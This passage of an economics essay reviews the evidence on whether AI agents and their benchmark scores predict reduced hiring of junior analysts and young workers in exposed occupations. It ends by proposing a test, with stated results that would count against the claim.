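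The analyst's pay depends on whether an agent can do the last part. If no agent can, the firm has no report without her, and her work could be worth up to 0.81, over four times what the whole report was worth before automation. If an agent can do that part with quality 0.9, she adds only 0.08, and the firm may well decide to do without her.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up the risk to each task, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. But in the example, an average can also hide how close the analyst is to losing her job. She is more valuable than ever once an agent has learned two of the three parts of her work, yet most of the reason to employ her disappears when it learns the third.

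The order of the tasks matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps, and that AI is used less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. A likely reason is that every handover between agent and person takes time. An agent that can find, clean and chart a set of figures may therefore save more labour than one that can do three unconnected tasks.

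Bottlenecks may also be temporary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment goes to the tasks with the least data, and in the long run machines do every task. This result describes the limit of a model, so we can infer little from it about the next five years, but it shows that dependence between tasks need not protect jobs forever.

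### Young workers in exposed US occupations

Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect, so employment data are needed. The strongest sign of an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. The paper divides occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do.

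Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three fifths. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

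Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell because employers hired fewer of them, not because they left or lost their jobs at a faster rate than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing labour, and most rival explanations don't predict it.

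Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from courses and textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. A new analyst has mostly the first kind. The researchers call their findings descriptive, however, and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) cites businesses' reports that AI still had a limited effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but don't seem to be a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

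Their August paper reports that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Occupations such as construction are sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

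Another possible explanation, that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, fits the evidence poorly. The result hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. They also found that young workers in exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, but that by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, their relative position was back to about its 2018–2019 level. A correction of over-hiring should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

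Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimate from 18 points to 9, and from 19 to 6 in a second sample, where it is no longer statistically significant. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic might have made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Alternatively, AI may be best at the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. These data can't show which is right.

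Remote work is another possible explanation, because it may make inexperienced staff harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a large gap after adjusting for remote work. But they note that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounts for much of the link with AI.

ADP's clients also may not be representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large census survey, small enough that it could easily have been due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, where many analysts work, the two sources agree much better, at 23 and 21 points. The decline therefore seems real for young people in white-collar industries, but its size in the whole economy and how much of it AI caused remain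 uncertain.

### Employers that use AI and employers that don't

Humlum and Vestergaard could examine whether a particular employer had adopted AI, which the ADP records don't show. They linked their Danish surveys to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after November 2022. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2%.

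The comparison over time matters because workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use already earned about 9% more than similar non-users before chatbots existed. Comparing the two groups only in 2024 would have made this gap look like an effect of AI.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has also declined in Denmark. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their hiring of young workers any more than other workplaces did. This is the best evidence against attributing the American decline to AI.

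Comparing firms that have adopted AI with those that haven't is not conclusive, because firms may cut hiring before they adopt it. One IT services firm told the Federal Reserve that it had paused hiring while it considered using AI, according to Axios. That firm would count as a non-adopter that reduced its hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline among exposed young workers was sharpest in the US states that use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

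The Danish records also end before agents could do much research alone. They are strong evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about what employers did with agents in 2026.

### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked a broader measure, the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. Their first report, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, found broad stability. The update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

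Yale's finding and the ADP result can both be true. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall among those exposed young workers amounts to about 1% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011), which is easy to miss in the overall mix of occupations.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which counts the tasks that people use Claude for at work and gives more weight to automated use. Using this measure, Anthropic found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. The study could detect a rise of about one percentage point. In a quarter of the US labour force of roughly 170 million, that is more than 400,000 people, so a substantial loss of jobs could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also found that people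 aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was only just statistically significant.

Later studies have come closer to finding an effect on unemployment. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. The rise comes from people taking longer to find new jobs, not from faster job losses. In January, the Dallas Fed had reported that the main problem was young people failing to get first jobs in exposed occupations, rather than unemployed people struggling to find work. The difficulty may have spread to unemployed workers during the year, but differences in method could also explain the contrast.

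AI exposure doesn't account for the whole slowdown in hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

Two findings about new graduates differ but can both be true. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates in the most exposed subjects had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower at first, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Unemployment figures can miss such changes because a finance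 graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and because an average over all subjects can hide a decline in a few.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Main result | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | ADP payrolls | people aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations | data to June 2026 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and pay records | users and non-users of chatbots, and their workplaces | no effect on pay or hours; more than 2% ruled out | data to December 2024 |
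| Yale Budget Lab, as reported by EconoTimes | AI use, employment and the mix of occupations | occupations with more and less AI use | no clear link | October 2026 update |
| Anthropic | US household survey | most exposed quarter and workers with no exposure | no significant rise in unemployment; 14% fewer job starts among the young | March 2026 |
| Kaymak | moves in and out of unemployment | more and less exposed occupations | unemployment up more where exposure is higher | November 2026 |
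| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey | recent graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | no significant rise in graduates' unemployment | summer 2026 |

### Analysts, economists and junior finance staff

Financial analysts are among the most exposed occupations on Anthropic's measure, so they should be among the first workers to show any effect. The gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services is consistent with an effect on analysts, but those industries also employ programmers, lawyers and clerks. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings in any of the 11 occupations they studied, which include accountants, financial advisers and marketing professionals. Their estimates for single occupations are less precise than their overall estimate.

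Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) puts the gap in job postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 29% in September, down from 40% in July. A measure that moves 11 percentage points in two months is a poor guide to a trend, and job postings do not measure actual hiring.

AI might affect pay instead of employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) report that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high AI use, but they found no detectable effect on employment. The decline was concentrated among low earners, and top earners showed no significant effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that young people's employment fell while base salaries changed little. Their data leave out bonuses, which are a large part of pay in finance, so a cut in junior bankers'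 bonuses wouldn't show up.

Economists have begun to estimate AI's effect on their own work. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, wrote in November that about ten people with AI could do much of its analytical work. He was not proposing job cuts, and he considers meetings, testimony and persuasion less exposed to AI. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had helped increase demand for economists. The two views, both reported by EconoTimes, are compatible because Furman's estimate holds the amount of analysis fixed, while Mulligan saw demand for it grow.

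Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior staff will come from if junior roles disappear. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts saves their salaries now, but in ten years it may run short of people who can review agents' reports. Each firm also has a reason to let its competitors train junior analysts.

The first effects on analysts may not appear in employment figures. A client can stop commissioning freelancers, or ask a consultancy for a lower fee, without anyone losing a salaried job.

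### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements are a separate kind of evidence. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

The count measures how often companies give AI as a reason for job cuts, not how many jobs AI now does. An executive who hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, or in the hope that agents will soon be good enough to do the work. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) cautions that it is too soon to know how much AI is to blame, whatever companies say in public.

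Companies may also attribute too few layoffs to AI because they fear bad publicity. Even if they were all candid, layoffs would be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, since the payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment happens through hiring.

To tell whether an announced layoff reflects replacement by agents, one would need to know which tasks the dismissed people did, whether agents do them now, and whether the company later hired others for the same work. Checking this for a random sample of 200 layoffs attributed to AI would be more informative than a larger count.

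### Have benchmark scores predicted anything yet?

The employment studies described here use exposure ratings, records of AI use or surveys of adoption as predictors, and none uses benchmark scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite rising scores on software benchmarks and GDPval, but only as background.

The closest evidence concerns exposure ratings from 2023, which estimated whether a language model could make each task at least twice as fast. Anthropic later found that 97% of observed Claude use was for tasks these ratings had marked as feasible. So the ratings were good at showing where AI would not be used, but much worse at showing how far its use would spread. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed Claude use covered only 33%.

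Anthropic also compared its measure with the US government's employment projections. Projected growth to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional 10 points of observed exposure. The older ratings alone showed no such relationship. This suggests that measured use adds information that estimates of ability lack, but it will be years before anyone can tell whether the projections were right.

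Simply plotting benchmark scores against employment would prove little. Suppose agents score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in four successive years, while an index of junior analysts' employment falls from 100 to 97, 95 and 90. The correlation is −0.98. But the scores rise by the same amount each year, so the calendar year has the same correlation with employment, as does anything else that rose steadily over the period. Because each series has only one trend, the data can't distinguish the effect of AI from the after-effects of the pandemic.

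Young people's employment began to lag in early 2023, but in FutureSearch's 2024 test the best agents still failed at most of an analyst's research. This timing makes it hard to link the decline directly to benchmark results. If AI reduced the hiring of junior analysts that early, it must have done so by helping their senior colleagues or by changing what employers expected, and a benchmark of agents working alone measures neither effect.

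### A test that could support the claim

A convincing test would use the fact that agents learn different tasks at different times. In June 2026, for example, they were much better at analysing earnings reports than at financial modelling. If scores predict replacement, we should see employers reduce paid hours for earnings analysis before they reduce them for financial modelling.

The researchers would first publish scores for each task and the share of hours that each occupation spends on it. They would also set a pass mark for each task in advance, so that nobody could choose it later to fit the employment data. The mark would be the success rate at which an agent plus a reviewer becomes cheaper than a person. With GDPval's average times, that is about 27% (109/404), but it would be higher for work that takes long to check or where mistakes are expensive.

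Next, researchers would measure adoption directly, from logs of what agents did and how much of their work employers accepted. Firms may react to AI before they use it, which is why Revelio Labs tracks exposure and adoption separately. Adoption is difficult to measure, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not add it to the ADP data because the firms are anonymous. A country like Denmark, which can link workplace surveys to pay records, would be a good place for the test.

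The outcomes would be hours, hiring and pay, including bonuses and payments to freelancers. The simplest estimate is

effect = change in hours for affected work − change in hours for similar unaffected work

If hours in jobs centred on earnings reports fall by 30% in the two years after agents pass the mark, and hours in comparable jobs that agents can't yet do fall by 8%, the estimated effect is −22 percentage points. The comparable jobs should have similar pay, education, scope for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, and hours in both groups should have followed the same trend before agents passed the mark.

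The researchers have to compare whole jobs, not two tasks within the same job. An analyst who no longer has to read earnings reports may spend the time on modelling, so hours would fall on one task and rise on the other without any loss of work. The researchers should also add up hours across each industry, because a firm with agents may grow by taking clients from a firm without them.

Firms that choose to adopt agents may already be growing or shrinking for other reasons. A software vendor could give firms access in random order, which would make the early and late groups comparable. The date when a new model suddenly reaches the required standard on a task is also useful, because no single employer controls it.

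A test limited to a few analyst occupations would need records from many firms. Even with 608 occupations, the ADP study's estimate for young workers in the most exposed fifth had a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. A study with that precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point one.

### Results that would count against it

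The claim that good scores go with an ability to replace labour is hard to refute as long as nobody specifies what should happen and when. With the test above, several results would count against it:

- Hours fall just as much in comparable jobs where agents still fail. Something other than the agents' ability would then be the likely cause.
- Hiring drops well before agents pass the mark. Employers might be acting on expectations, but the scores would not be what predicts their behaviour.
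- Agents pass the mark and firms hardly use them. The claim about ability could survive this result, whereas the claim that good scores correspond directly to economic impact could not.
- Firms use agents heavily, and precise estimates show no fall in hours or hiring. This would repeat the Danish result with a much stronger technology. Demand or new tasks would then be making up for the hours saved.
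- Scores on analysts' tasks predict hours no better than the 2023 exposure ratings or a general index of AI capability. Agents might still be replacing people, but a special benchmark for analysts would add nothing to the forecast.

The researchers would also have to set a deadline, such as three years after agents pass the mark. Without one, a defender of the claim could always reply that employers need more time.
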